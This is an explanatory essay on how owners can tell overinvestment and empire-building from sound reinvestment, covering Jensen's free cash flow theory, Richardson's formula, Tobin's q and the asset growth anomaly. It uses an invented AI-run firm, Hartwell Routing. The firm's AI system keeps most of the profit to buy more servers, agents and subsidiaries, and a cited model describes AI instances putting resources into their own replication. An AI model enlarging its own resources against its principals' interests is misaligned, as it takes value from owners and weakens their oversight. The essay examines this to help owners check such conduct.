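# Spending on Self-Expansion as a Sign That an AI-Run Organization Serves Itself

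## What does it mean for an organization to serve itself?

Empire-building means enlarging an organization to benefit those who run it at the expense of the people it exists to serve. Economists have studied it for decades in human managers, mostly in large companies whose shareholders do not run them. It could also arise in an organization where AI systems make most operating and spending decisions. A few such organizations already exist. For example, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired* that a network of AI agents now runs three small digital businesses, with a human owner who sets the direction and approves the most important decisions.

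Hartwell Routing, an invented company, plans delivery routes for retailers. An AI system sets its prices, signs its customers and decides its budget. Outside shareholders own it, and a small human board meets four times a year. Its profit has risen to $100 million a year. The shareholders receive $5 million of that. The AI system spends the other $95 million on more servers, more AI agents and several new subsidiaries, and it proposes to do the same next year.

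The AI system serves the shareholders well by keeping the $95 million if the new servers and subsidiaries will eventually bring them more than they could have earned by investing the money elsewhere at the same risk. Plenty of owners are happy with a growing company that pays out almost nothing. The system serves itself if it expands whether or not the owners gain. The difference is clearest when good uses for the money run out, because a loyal manager would then return the cash instead of looking for something else to buy.

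Lo and Zhao (2026) draw a similar line in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, which presents a mathematical model of AI systems that compete for resources. An aligned AI instance gives up some of its resources to provide a service to humans, while a self-directed instance puts everything into its own replication. Neither needs any intention to reproduce, because systems whose behavior leads to more copies become more common. Shareholders can likewise ask who benefits from a company's growth without first settling what its AI system wants. The distinction is much harder to apply to a company than to the model, though. A server at Hartwell both plans routes for customers and enlarges the system that bought it, so nobody can divide the $95 million between service and replication from the invoices alone.

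### Principals, agents and surplus cash

The standard vocabulary comes from *Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976), which defines an agency relationship as one in which a principal hires an agent to do something for it and leaves some of the decisions to the agent. The principal is the person or body whose purposes the organization ought to serve, such as Hartwell's shareholders, a charity's donors, or a city's residents. Agency costs are the sum of what the principal spends on watching the agent, what the agent spends on reassuring the principal, and a "residual loss", the value lost because the agent's decisions still differ from those that would be best for the principal.

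Adam Smith complained in 1776 that company directors, who manage other people's money, will not watch over it as anxiously as partners watch over their own. Jensen and Meckling opened with this complaint and insisted that the problem is general, listing universities, cooperatives, unions and government bodies among the places where it occurs. In their definition the agent is a person. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) extends the definition to artificial agents and concludes that an agent with no interests of its own can still diverge from what its principal would have chosen.

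Retained earnings are the profit that an organization keeps instead of paying it to its owners. BDC, Canada's business development bank, calculates them as the balance at the start of the period, plus net income, minus dividends. The balance shows how much profit the owners did not receive, but not whether the organization still has the money. Hartwell adds $95 million to its balance this year, although it has already spent that money.

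The owners can judge that spending against the cost of capital, which is the usual measure and is the return they could earn elsewhere at the same risk. Hartwell's might be 10 percent, for example. A project's net present value is the money it will bring in later, converted into today's money at that rate, minus what it costs today. The textbook publisher OpenStax gives the rule as accepting a project if its net present value is positive and rejecting it if the value is negative.

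Suppose $40 million of Hartwell's $95 million goes into projects that return well over 10 percent, such as route planning for cities where customers are already waiting. The other $55 million buys more servers and agents, which will return $57.2 million after one year and nothing after that. Discounted at 10 percent, $57.2 million next year is worth 57.2 ÷ 1.10 = $52 million today. The net present value of the second purchase is therefore 52 − 55, or minus $3 million.

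The second project returns $2.2 million more than it cost, so Hartwell's reported earnings go up, but the shareholders are $3 million worse off than if they had received the $55 million and invested it at 10 percent. Rising profit therefore does not prove that a company is serving its owners, because it can increase its profit every year by withholding more of their money and earning something on it.

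The last term, free cash flow, is the most important. Jensen (1986), in *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers*, defined it as the cash left over after a firm has funded every project with a positive net present value. If Hartwell's profit all arrives as cash, its free cash flow is 100 − 40 = $60 million, of which the owners received $5 million and the AI system spent $55 million. Financial analysts often use the same phrase to mean operating cash minus all capital spending, including spending on projects that weren't worth funding. On that measure Hartwell's free cash flow is only $5 million, and the company looks as if it needs nearly all the cash it earns. Companies don't report Jensen's figure in their accounts because it requires a judgment about which projects are worth funding.

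### Jensen's argument

Jensen argued that managers benefit when their firm grows. Growth gives them more power by putting more resources under their control, and their pay tends to rise with sales growth. Firms also tend to reward middle managers with promotions rather than annual bonuses, which requires a steady supply of new posts that growth provides. Jensen cited Gordon Donaldson's 1984 study of twelve large American companies, in which Donaldson concluded that managers were maximizing the purchasing power available to them rather than the value of the firm.

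Others had described growth-seeking managers before him. William Baumol proposed in 1959 that managers maximize sales as long as profit stays adequate, and in 1962, as Chirat (2020) notes, he changed the objective to the growth rate of sales. Robin Marris built a broader theory of growth-seeking managers in 1964. Edith Penrose wrote in 1959 that a firm's managerial capacity both drives its growth and limits how fast it can grow. That limit may matter less in future, since *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) suggests that the obstacles to unbounded growth are intrinsic to humans and not to AI.

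Jensen added an account of where a firm's money comes from and who examines how it is used. A firm that needs outside money must go to lenders and investors, who examine the company, its managers and its plans. The price they will pay for its shares or bonds then makes their opinion public. Managers can spend cash from the firm's own operations without anyone's approval. Paying that cash out shrinks the resources under a manager's control and makes it more likely that the firm will need to raise outside money later. A manager who prefers to avoid both will keep the cash.

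A wasteful firm with efficient rivals should eventually fail, but Jensen observed that large surpluses tend to come from activities where competition is weak. These activities earn economic rents, meaning returns above what the same resources could earn elsewhere. So the firms with the most spare cash often face the least pressure from rivals. The remaining checks are the board of directors and the threat of a takeover. If both fail, the surplus goes into projects that earn less than the cost of capital, or is lost to inefficiency.

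The conflict is therefore more severe in some organizations than in others. Jensen thought it serious in organizations with large cash flows and low growth prospects, and worst in those that ought to shrink. His main example was the American oil industry after the price rises of the 1970s. Fast-growing firms with many profitable projects and no free cash flow largely avoid the conflict because they must regularly raise money in the capital markets. Stulz (2025), in *The Lessons of Michael C. Jensen*, also argues that the problem requires both large cash flows and poor opportunities. Managers without the cash cannot afford expensive mistakes, and the oil companies would probably not have bought unrelated businesses if they had had good opportunities in their own industry. In a 1993 address, Jensen extended the theory to once-successful firms that needed to shrink because of new technology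 or cheaper foreign producers.

The argument holds only if every link does, and some links depend more on human managers than others. An organization can escape scrutiny or face weak competition without a person in charge. If Hartwell can pay for its servers out of its own profits, no lender will ask what they are for. The motive is less certain, since Hartwell's AI system earns no salary and is not seeking a promotion, though a bigger budget still puts more resources under its control.

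### What the theory predicts

Jensen drew several predictions that others could check:

- Share prices should rise when a firm unexpectedly pays out more, and fall when it pays out less or asks for new funds. Firms with profitable projects that they cannot yet fund are the exception.
- Managers with large free cash flows and unused borrowing power should be more likely to make acquisitions that add little value or destroy it. Purchases outside the firm's own industry should do worst. In a declining industry, mergers between rivals should create value.
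- Many acquirers should have performed exceptionally well just before they buy, because that performance generated the cash.
- Takeovers paid for with cash or debt should produce larger gains than those paid for with shares, since firms that pay in shares are more likely to have real growth opportunities and little cash to spare.

The third of these is uncomfortable for Hartwell's shareholders. Excellent results are normally a reason to trust a manager with more money, but Jensen argues that they also make it easiest for managers to waste it. His remedy was to make firms pay out the cash, preferably as debt payments, because lenders can take a firm to court if it defaults, while shareholders have no such recourse when they don't get a dividend they expected.

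Jensen's paper became the second most cited of his career, although, as Stulz points out, it appeared in a proceedings issue and never went through ordinary refereeing. Jensen wrote that he had found no data inconsistent with the theory, but that many of its predictions remained untested. He considered the theory one of roughly a dozen explanations of takeovers, all of which he thought had some relevance. Its predictions concern averages across many firms, so an owner can use them to choose which firms to examine, but they cannot show that a particular manager is disloyal.

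### Three explanations for the same spending

Heavy reinvestment has at least three possible explanations. The firm may have good opportunities. Its managers may have made an honest error, sincerely believing in projects that turn out badly. Or they may be serving themselves. Hartwell's $55 million fits all of them, depending on what the AI system expected and what the money really earns:

| Explanation | Return the AI system expects | Return the project earns | Net present value |
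|---|---|---|---|
| Good opportunity | 12% | 12% | +$1 million |
| Honest error | 12% | 4% | −$3 million |
| Self-service | 4% | 4% | −$3 million |

In every row, the accounts for the year show $55 million spent on servers and agents, so the spending alone doesn't distinguish the three cases. The returns a year later help to separate the good opportunity from the other two, though imperfectly, since sound projects sometimes fail through bad luck. They don't help to distinguish error from self-service, because those two differ only in what the organization expected when it spent the money, which the accounts don't record.

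Economists who study corporate investment have faced this difficulty. Since the late 1980s, they have repeatedly found that firms invest more when they have more cash, even after allowing for how good their opportunities are. *CEO Overconfidence and Corporate Investment* (Malmendier and Tate, 2004) describes two established explanations and adds a third, overconfidence. In the first, the agency view, managers want larger empires, so extra cash lets them overinvest more. In the second, loyal managers know that the market undervalues their shares and refuse to sell them cheaply, so extra cash lets them fund good projects that they would otherwise have skipped. The correlation alone therefore doesn't show whether extra cash leads to more waste or less.

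Their own proposed explanation was overconfidence. In their model, which sets the interest rate at zero for simplicity, a chief executive who judges returns accurately keeps investing until the last dollar brings back exactly one dollar. An executive who overestimates returns by 10 percent continues until the last dollar brings back about 91 cents. Such executives are fully loyal, but they also believe that the market undervalues their company, so they avoid issuing shares, and their spending rises as cash comes in. Heaton (2019), in *Managerial optimism*, likewise argues that optimism explains overinvestment even if managers are loyal.

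To test the idea, Malmendier and Tate inferred what executives believed from their personal holdings, using data on 477 large American companies between 1980 and 1994. A chief executive whose wealth already depends heavily on the company should cash in stock options fairly early, so they classed those who persistently held on as overconfident. These executives did not beat the market on average, so they were probably not acting on inside knowledge. Their firms' investment followed cash flow significantly more closely than other firms' did, especially where the firm depended on issuing shares. This is good evidence that honest error contributes to the pattern, but it does not rule out self-interest in these firms or the others.

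The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Better disclosure and pay tied to the share price are meant for a manager with the wrong aims. Malmendier and Tate argue that these measures may do little about an overconfident manager, who already believes he is acting for the shareholders, and that a more active board or limits on the use of internal funds may be needed instead. The two could infer an executive's beliefs from his personal portfolio. Hartwell's AI system has no portfolio, so the company's shareholders would need some other record of what it expected when it spent the $55 million.

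## How can overinvestment be told from good investment?

Hartwell's shareholders cannot see what its AI system expected to earn, but they can see what other companies spend. If firms of similar size, age and prospects spend $10 million a year on new projects and Hartwell spends $18 million, Hartwell should be able to explain the extra $8 million. Scott Richardson, an accounting researcher, turned this comparison into a formula in 2006, and many later studies of overinvestment use some version of it.

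### Richardson's formula

Richardson adds up what a firm spends on capital equipment, acquisitions and research, and subtracts whatever it receives from selling property and equipment. He then splits the total twice:

- Total investment = maintenance + new investment
- New investment = expected new investment + overinvestment

Maintenance spending keeps existing assets working. Richardson approximates it with depreciation and amortization, the yearly accounting charges for assets that wear out or expire. The average firm in his sample invested 13.1 percent of its assets a year, and maintenance made up 5.7 percentage points of that, or about 44 percent of the investment. The approximation works well when the accounting schedule matches how long a machine actually lasts, but it works poorly for research.

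Expected new investment comes from a regression, a statistical method that finds the weighted sum of several known quantities that best predicts another. Richardson's prediction for each firm in each year is:

Expected new investment = a + b₁(growth opportunities) + b₂(debt) + b₃(cash) + b₄(age) + b₅(size) + b₆(share return) + b₇(previous new investment) + industry effect + year effect

Richardson measures every firm-specific predictor in the year before the investment, and he divides investment by total assets so that large and small firms are comparable. The predictors cover the ordinary reasons why one firm invests more than another. A firm with heavy debts or little cash has less to spend, an old and large firm may have fewer investment opportunities left, and a rising share price often reflects good prospects that the accounts do not yet show. Richardson counts any investment above the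 predicted level as overinvestment and any shortfall below it as underinvestment.

Growth opportunities are the hardest of these to measure. Richardson estimates what the firm would be worth without any growth and divides that by its market value. In its simplest form, the estimate is:

Value without growth = book value + 1.24 × (earnings − 12% of opening book value)

Book value is the owners' stake as recorded in the accounts, and 12 percent is the return that Richardson assumes investors require. The 1.24 comes from his assumption that 62 percent of any profit above that return persists into the next year, which gives 0.62 ÷ (1.12 − 0.62). A firm that starts and ends the year with a book value of $100 million and earns $20 million has $8 million of extra profit, so its value without growth is about $110 million. If the stock market values it at $220 million, the ratio is 0.5. Investors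 are then paying the other half of the price for future growth, so a low ratio means good opportunities.

The same prediction gives Richardson a number for Jensen's free cash flow:

Free cash flow = operating cash flow − maintenance − expected new investment

Jensen's definition needed a judgment about which projects were worth funding. Richardson replaces that judgment with what firms of the same kind usually spend. He also adds research spending back to operating cash flow, because accountants have already deducted it.

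Hartwell's accounts for an earlier year, when the company was smaller, show how this works:

| Hartwell's cash in an earlier year | $ million |
|---|---|
| Operating cash flow | 30 |
| Spent on maintenance | 8 |
| Spent on new investment | 18 |
| Paid to shareholders | 2 |
| Added to its cash balance | 2 |

Suppose the regression predicts new investment of $10 million. Free cash flow is then 30 − 8 − 10 = $12 million, and overinvestment is 18 − 10 = $8 million. The AI system has overinvested two thirds of the company's free cash flow. It has paid half of the remaining $4 million to shareholders and kept the other half in the bank.

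Richardson applied the formula to about 58,000 annual observations of American nonfinancial firms from 1988 to 2002. Firms with positive free cash flow overinvested an average of about 20 percent of it, so Hartwell's share is more than three times the average. Overinvestment was concentrated in the firms with the most free cash flow, as Jensen had predicted, and firms with activist shareholders overinvested less. Activists may have restrained the managers, or they may have bought into firms that were already careful.

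### What else ends up in the remainder

This formula treats any investment the regression does not predict as overinvestment. Suppose Hartwell signs a large retailer as a customer in March and buys $6 million of servers to handle the work. The predictors all date from the previous year, so the formula counts the servers as overinvestment, even though any shareholder would welcome the purchase.

An error of this kind also distorts free cash flow, because expected new investment is subtracted in both calculations. If the right prediction for Hartwell was $13 million instead of $10 million, its overinvestment was really $5 million and its free cash flow $9 million, each $3 million less than calculated. Across thousands of firms, such errors will make measured overinvestment and free cash flow rise together even if no manager wastes anything. Guariglia and Yang (2016), in *A balancing act*, applied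 a version of the formula to Chinese companies and argued that subtracting expected investment stops free cash flow from standing in for good opportunities. That is true only to the extent that the prediction captures those opportunities.

This type of regression also forces the remainders to average zero across all the firms in the sample, and the industry effects force them to average zero within each industry. If every route-planning company spends $18 million a year where only $10 million is worthwhile, the regression will treat $18 million as normal. Hartwell's measured overinvestment then falls to zero and its free cash flow to 30 − 8 − 18 = $4 million, all of which it paid out or saved, so it appears restrained. Richardson's version could still detect an industry that overbuilds for a year or two and then stops. Guariglia and Yang included a separate effect for each industry in each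 year, which also removes most of an industry-wide boom. If AI systems came to run most firms in an industry and all of them expanded too fast, shareholders could use the formula to find which firms were expanding fastest, but not to learn that all of them were expanding too fast.

Two of the predictors, the previous year's new investment and cash, can also hide overinvestment. Guariglia and Yang estimated that each extra dollar of new investment raised the next year's expected amount by about 41 cents. At that rate, if Hartwell spends $18 million every year when $10 million would be right, the prediction rises to about $13.3 million, and measured overinvestment falls from $8 million to $4.7 million. In the Chinese data, firms with more cash invested more the following year, so the regression counts some spending of spare cash as normal, although Jensen was worried about this habit.

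Richardson knew that his model was imperfect, but he argued that this was acceptable as long as his measure was correlated with true overinvestment, and he got similar results with other predictors and other assumptions about the cost of capital. He also thought that a statistical accident would not have produced a link concentrated in firms with positive free cash flow and weaker in firms with better governance. Bergstresser (2006), in *Discussion of "Overinvestment of free cash flow"*, accepted that firms' investment follows their cash too closely but was not convinced by Richardson's evidence about why. This distinction seems right, because the double-counted errors could explain much of the pattern Richardson took as support, and an association with governance is weak evidence when firms and shareholders choose each other.

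### Tobin's q and its errors

Most economists measure investment opportunities with Tobin's q, a firm's market value divided by the replacement cost of its assets. James Tobin argued in 1969 that a firm should invest when q is above one. If investors value a company at $300 million and its assets would cost $200 million to replace, q is 1.5, and each dollar of assets is worth $1.50 to the company's owners on average. In the standard theory, investment depends only on q, so cash flow should make no difference once a researcher has controlled for q.

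In practice cash flow nearly always seems to make a difference, and Erickson and Whited (2000), in *Measurement Error and the Relationship between Investment and q*, asked whether bad measurement of q was the reason. A manager's decision depends on what the next dollar of assets will bring in, known as marginal q. Researchers instead divide the stock market's value of the whole firm by the replacement cost of its assets, and this average equals marginal q only under special conditions, including perfect competition. For example, Hartwell might have an exclusive contract that makes its existing servers very profitable while one more server would earn nothing. Investors may also misjudge the company, and researchers have to estimate replacement cost from accounts that were not designed for the purpose and leave out most spending on software, training and other intangible investment.

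Their sample was 737 American manufacturing firms from 1992 to 1995. They estimated that just over 40 percent of the variation in measured q reflected true marginal q. After they corrected for this measurement error, the effect of cash flow on investment became small and statistically insignificant, even among firms that seemed short of money.

Measurement error in q can make cash appear to drive investment. Suppose two firms both have a measured q of 1.5, but the true figure is 1.2 for one and 1.8 for the other. The firm with the better prospects probably earns more cash now, and it rightly invests more. A researcher who sees only the measured figures would think the firms had equal opportunities and conclude that cash drives investment. *The effects of q and cash flow on investment* (Abel, 2018) derives the same result mathematically. In its model, firms can raise money freely, yet error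 in q alone makes investment appear to follow cash flow, and the false effect is larger for faster-growing firms.

Galvao, Montes-Rojas and colleagues (2017) applied a different correction to American firms and found that q mattered more than earlier estimates had suggested, but that cash flow still mattered. Better data help only partly. Peters and Taylor (2014), in *Intangible Capital and the Investment-q Relation*, included intangible assets when calculating q and predicted investment noticeably better, but true q accounted for only 49 to 73 percent of the variation in their improved measure.

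Like Tobin's q, Richardson's ratio compares a stock market price with accounting figures, so it has most of the same errors. The problem was worse in China, where Guariglia and Yang found that Tobin's q did little to predict investment and that past profits predicted it better. The $8 million figure for Hartwell is therefore much less precise than it looks. A measure this noisy can help rank a large group of firms, but it is weak evidence that any one of them overinvested.

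### Waste or a shortage of money

Even if a firm's investment does rise and fall with its cash, the firm may have been short of money for good projects, which economists call a financing constraint. This can happen even when the firm's shares are fairly priced, because lenders know less than managers do and charge extra for the risk. Paying out the extra cash would make such a firm worse off.

Guariglia and Yang tried to separate the two causes, agency costs and financing constraints, using 2,113 listed Chinese companies from 1998 to 2014. They sorted each company's yearly results by whether it had invested more or less than predicted and whether its free cash flow was positive or negative. Agency costs should make overinvestment rise with cash among companies that have plenty, while financing constraints should make underinvestment worse as cash runs short.

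They found both patterns. Among overinvesting firms with positive free cash flow, each extra dollar of free cash flow went with about 2 cents more overinvestment at firms that overinvested a little and about 6 cents more at firms that overinvested a lot. Among underinvesting firms with negative free cash flow, each extra dollar of shortfall went with 3 to 9 cents more underinvestment, and the figure was highest for the firms that underinvested most. Low investment with negative free cash flow was also more common, with 6,355 yearly results compared with 3,785 for high investment with positive free cash flow.

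Guariglia and Yang then checked whether each pattern was strongest in the firms where its supposed cause was strongest. Underinvestment responded most to cash in firms that scored high on two published indexes of financing constraints. Overinvestment responded most in firms where managers held no shares, and in firms with large "other receivables", an accounting entry that controlling shareholders in China have often used to borrow money from the company. This is better evidence for agency costs than the formula alone, because it ties the excess spending to an independent sign of self-dealing. However, several of the comparisons were statistically weak. After 2008, the link between cash flow and underinvestment shrank but remained significant, while the link between free cash flow and overinvestment became insignificant. Guariglia and Yang suggested that a 2005 reform, which made state-held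 shares tradable, had given controlling shareholders more reason to watch managers.

A firm can also have both problems at different times. *Cash Flow Sensitivity of Investment* (Hovakimian and Hovakimian, 2005) found that firms whose spending closely follows their cash tend to underinvest when cash is low and overinvest when it is high. An owner who looked only at the low-cash years would conclude that such a firm needed more money.

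Hartwell doesn't look short of money. In the same year that it spent $8 million more than predicted, it paid a dividend and added to its cash balance, both of which are signs that a firm is not financially constrained under one of the indexes that Guariglia and Yang used. The remaining explanations for the extra spending are a good opportunity that the regression missed, an honest mistake, or Hartwell serving itself.

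### How far firms overinvest on average

Because the remainders average zero, Richardson's formula cannot show whether firms as a group invest too much. To find out, researchers need to know what a firm would do if its managers cared only about the shareholders. Nobody can observe such a firm, so economists build a mathematical model of a firm whose managers have a conflict of interest, adjust the model until it matches real data, and then remove the conflict to see what changes. They call this structural estimation.

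*Agency Conflicts and Investment* (Elkamhi, Kim and colleagues, 2022) models a firm with a series of investment opportunities and a product price that fluctuates randomly. The manager decides when to make each investment and how much to borrow for it. He owns about 5.7 percent of the firm, diverts a small share of net income to himself, and receives pay that grows with the firm. Overinvestment in this model means investing sooner than the shareholders would want.

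The two temptations have opposite effects on when the manager invests. In one version of the model, the price starts at 5, and shareholders would want the firm to make its second investment when the price reaches about 9.4. If the manager's pay grows with the firm and he diverts nothing, he invests at 6.6. If he diverts income but his pay doesn't depend on the firm's size, he waits until 10.7, because the firm has to borrow for every investment and interest payments reduce the net income he can divert.

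Elkamhi and colleagues set the strength of both temptations so that the simulated firms matched American companies' debt, q and executive pay. They estimate that the average firm invests about 7.8 percent more than it would without a conflict of interest, and that the conflict lowers its value by about 2.1 percent. A firm whose shareholders would want $10 million of new projects would spend about $10.8 million. Hartwell spent $18 million, so its excess is about ten times the average.

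The 7.8 percent figure deserves some caution because it depends on the model's assumptions. Firms in the model must borrow to invest, so they never have the spare cash at the center of Jensen's argument. Most of the lost value comes from managers diverting income, and little from growing too fast. Nikolov and Whited (2014), in *Agency Conflicts and Cash*, estimated that managers' perquisites affect how much cash firms hold more than size-based pay does. In Nikolov and Schmid's model, from *Testing Dynamic Agency Theory via Structural Estimation* (2013), the conflict between managers and investors is substantial but leads to underinvestment. Whether a manager spends too much or too little depends on what the modeler assumes the manager wants, and these models assume a person who can enjoy a salary and perquisites.

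### Firms that invest too little

Recent evidence suggests that American companies invest too little. Germán Gutiérrez and Thomas Philippon found that private investment had been weak relative to profits and Tobin's q since the early 2000s, according to their paper's abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Why has investment been weak?* (2017). *Corporate Discount Rates* (Gormsen and Huber, 2025) puts the shortfall at more than 20 percent of the American capital stock by 2019.

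Gormsen and Huber looked for the cause in hurdle rates, the minimum returns that companies require before they approve a project. Managers sometimes mention these rates on quarterly calls with stock analysts, so Gormsen and Huber used 74,000 paragraphs of call transcripts from 2002 to 2021 to collect figures for about 2,500 large firms in 20 countries. In theory a firm's hurdle rate should follow its cost of capital, but most firms left the rate alone for years while their cost of capital fell. In the United States, the average gap between the two widened by about 2.5 percentage points. When a firm's gap grew by one point, its investment rate over the following year was 0.8 points lower. When Gormsen and Huber included the gap in their calculation of q, it accounted for most of the missing investment.

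Spending above the norm can benefit shareholders when other firms reject profitable projects. Gormsen and Huber (2025) report in *Firms' Discount Rates and Investment* that the average gap between American firms' hurdle rates and their cost of capital had reached 5 percentage points by 2020. Suppose that Hartwell's rivals all have a cost of capital of 10 percent and a hurdle rate of 15 percent. They will reject a $10 million project that returns 12 percent after a year, although its net present value is $11.2 million ÷ 1.10 − $10 million, or about $180,000. If Hartwell accepts such projects, its new investment will exceed the regression's prediction, and Richardson's formula will count the excess as overinvestment even though Hartwell's shareholders are better off.

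A high hurdle rate may itself be a defense against empire-building. Many of the managers on the calls said that a stable rate benefits investors because it keeps managers from expanding for its own sake. Firms with more market power widened the gap between their hurdle rate and their cost of capital. Firms with little market power did not widen it much, probably because competition makes it expensive to turn down profitable projects. Jensen expected firms with more market power to put surplus cash into bad projects, but many of them seem to have turned down good ones instead.

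Some of the shortfall may not be real. A firm with market power can have a high q because its existing business is so profitable, even if its next project would earn very little. Gormsen and Huber accept this as a rival explanation, but argue that hurdle rates rose enough relative to the cost of capital to explain much of the shortfall without it. Their estimate and the 7.8 percent from Elkamhi and colleagues also use different benchmarks. Gormsen and Huber compare investment with the level that share prices seem to justify, while Elkamhi and colleagues compare it with the choices of a hypothetical loyal manager. Neither result establishes whether the typical firm overinvests or underinvests, so an owner who uses the typical firm as a benchmark does not know whether that benchmark is too high or too low.

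Hurdle rates offer an owner a more direct check. Gormsen and Huber found that firms with higher hurdle rates reported higher realized returns on their projects, so the stated rates reflect how firms actually invest. Hartwell's shareholders could require its AI system to state its hurdle rate in advance and to record each project's expected return before spending the money. If it promised 15 percent and a long run of projects earned 4 percent, the shareholders would have much stronger evidence of overinvestment than an $8 million gap between Hartwell and its peers provides.

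## Is fast growth itself a warning sign?

Shareholders can measure how fast their company grows from two balance sheets, even if they cannot get a record of what a manager expected. Suppose Hartwell began the year with total assets of $380 million. It kept $95 million of profit, so if its debts did not change, its assets grew 25 percent to $475 million. For several decades, the American companies whose assets grew fastest went on to earn much lower returns for their shareholders than the slowest-growing companies. Finance researchers call this the asset growth anomaly because standard models of risk do not explain it.

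### Sorting companies by growth

Cooper, Gulen and Schill (2008), in *Asset Growth and the Cross‐Section of Stock Returns*, studied listed American companies from 1968 to 2003. Every June, after investors had had time to read the accounts, they ranked the companies by the percentage change in their total assets over the last financial year and divided them into ten equal groups. They then measured each group's share returns from July to the following June.

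When they weighted companies by market value, the fastest-growing tenth returned 13 percentage points a year less than the slowest-growing tenth. When they counted every company equally and adjusted for risk, the slowest growers returned 9.1 points a year more than expected and the fastest growers 10.4 points less, a gap of 19.5 points. Weighting by market value cut this risk-adjusted gap to 8.4 points. The weighting matters because about 60 percent of listed American companies are microcaps, tiny firms that together make up about 3 percent of the market's value, and an equal-weighted average mostly describes them. Cooper, Gulen and Schill reported in a 2015 follow-up, *The Asset Growth Effect in Stock Returns*, that the gap lasted for up to five years after the growth.

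In *Capital Investments and Stock Returns*, Titman, Wei and Xie (2004) had already studied capital spending alone. They divided each company's capital spending by its sales and compared the result with the company's own average over the previous three years. A company that spent 10 cents per dollar of sales in each of those years and 15 cents this year has abnormal capital investment of 15 ÷ 10 − 1 = 0.5, or 50 percent. Shares of companies that sharply raised their spending later returned less than benchmark portfolios of similar shares. Unlike Richardson's formula, this measure compares each company only with its own past, so a company that has overspent steadily for years will look normal.

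Growth in total assets is a cruder measure of investment. Cooper, Gulen and Ion (2018), in *The Use of Asset Growth in Empirical Asset Pricing Models*, point out that a company that buys equipment with cash it already holds shows no growth, since one asset replaces another. Total assets can also rise because customers pay late or goods go unsold, and they leave out most intangible investment. Hartwell's 25 percent growth comes from keeping the $95 million. It would have been the same if the AI system had left the money in the bank, and zero if the company had paid out its whole profit.

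### The case for empire-building

As Jensen would have expected, Titman and colleagues found that the link between heavy spending and low returns was stronger in companies with high cash flow and low debt, whose managers have more freedom to spend. The link was statistically significant only in periods when hostile takeovers, purchases of a company against its managers' wishes, were less common. The asset growth gap likewise shrank in periods when outsiders watched companies more closely.

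Waste alone cannot produce low returns in later years, however. Hartwell paid $55 million for servers and agents worth $52 million. If investors had understood this on the day of the purchase, the company's market value would have dropped by $3 million at once, and anyone who bought shares the next day could have expected a normal return. Shares do badly over the following year only if investors discover the waste slowly. Titman and colleagues therefore argue that investors underreact to signs of empire-building. On this account, the anomaly would disappear if investors learned to recognize empire-builders, even if managers wasted as much as before.

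The evidence on takeovers fits this explanation but is thin. Most American hostile takeovers came in one wave in the 1980s, so the comparison between periods depends heavily on a single episode. *Understanding the asset growth anomaly* reports another change after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which tightened the rules on American companies' accounts. A strategy of buying slow growers and betting against fast growers, weighted by market value, had earned 0.81 percent a month. After the act it lost 0.19 percent a month, statistically indistinguishable from zero. But the paper traces much of the return gap between slow and fast growers to accounting entries that managers can use to inflate earnings, which investors may have taken at face value. Stricter accounting could have closed that gap without changing how much managers spent.

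### Low returns without waste

A company's cost of capital is also the return that its shareholders expect. A company that can raise money cheaply is right to invest more, and its shareholders should expect to earn less. Fast growth and low returns will then appear together even if nobody has made a mistake. Watanabe, Xu and colleagues (2012), in *The asset growth effect*, explain this with a formula from a model by Dongmei Li and Lu Zhang:

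1 + cost of capital = (Π + 1 − δ) ÷ (1 + λ × I/K)

I/K is the year's investment divided by the company's existing assets. Π is what a dollar of assets earns next year, δ is the share of assets that wears out, and λ measures how expensive it is to expand quickly. The numerator is what one more dollar of assets will be worth next year, and the denominator is what it costs to add that dollar of assets today. A loyal manager invests until the ratio matches the return shareholders require.

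Suppose companies A and B both have Π = 0.255, δ = 0.10 and λ = 0.5, so the top of the fraction is 1.155 for each. A's shareholders require a 10 percent return, so A should invest 10 percent of its assets, because 1.155 ÷ 1.05 = 1.10. B's shareholders require only 5 percent, perhaps because its business is safer, so B should invest 20 percent, because 1.155 ÷ 1.10 = 1.05. If both managers invest what they should, A only replaces what wears out, while B grows by 10 percent and earns its shareholders half the rate of return. Other theories give the same result if each new project earns less than the last, or if a company becomes safer once it has turned a risky opportunity into a working asset.

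Hou, Xue and Zhang (2015), in *Digesting Anomalies*, built this idea into a model that explains share returns by four factors: the whole market, company size, investment and profitability. They examined nearly 80 anomalies and found that about half were insignificant across the broad market. Their model usually explained the rest at least as well as older models. This is the most impressive result for the cost-of-capital explanation, but the model measures investment by growth in total assets.

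Cooper, Gulen and Ion rebuilt the model with other measures in place of asset growth. The original failed to explain 5 of 35 anomalies. The version using capital spending failed on 15, while the version using growth in current assets other than cash, such as unpaid customer bills and unsold goods, failed on only 8. If the theory were the reason for the model's success, capital spending should have worked at least as well as growth in those current assets. The result also fits poorly with the empire-building explanation, since an empire-builder doesn't want unpaid bills and unsold goods.

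The formula also implies that when λ is high, the same difference in investment goes with a larger difference in returns, so the anomaly should be stronger in companies that have trouble raising money. Li and Zhang (2010) tested this in *Does q-theory with investment frictions explain anomalies in the cross section* and found only weak evidence of it for asset growth and none for abnormal capital investment.

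### Investors who pay too much for growth

Investors may expect recent growth to continue and overpay for it, so the shares can disappoint even if the managers are loyal and their projects sound. Alpha Architect's *What Is behind the Asset Growth and Investment Growth Anomalies?* (2015) describes a study of the stock market as a whole, in which high asset growth went with more optimistic analyst forecasts, then with downward revisions and disappointing earnings. A low cost of capital does not explain the analysts' excess optimism, but empire-building could, if they mistook wasteful projects for good ones. Managers may also sell new shares when the price is too high, so that assets grow shortly before the price falls.

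If investors' mistakes cause the gap, something must prevent professional traders from profiting from those mistakes and so correcting them. One possible obstacle is that betting against a company is expensive and risky, especially when its share price is volatile. Lipson, Mortal and Schill found in 2011 that the gap was larger among American shares with bigger price swings unrelated to the wider market. In the same year, Lam and Wei compared the explanation based on trading obstacles with the one based on the cost of capital and found a similar amount of evidence for each.

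### Evidence from other countries

Watanabe and colleagues looked for the anomaly in 43 stock markets between 1982 and 2010. Across the 42 markets outside the United States, stocks of the slowest-growing tenth of companies returned 6.4 percent a year more than those of the fastest-growing tenth, or 4.0 percent more when the researchers weighted companies by market value. Slow growers did better in 30 of the 43 markets and worse in the other 13. This variation let the researchers ask what the markets with the largest gaps had in common.

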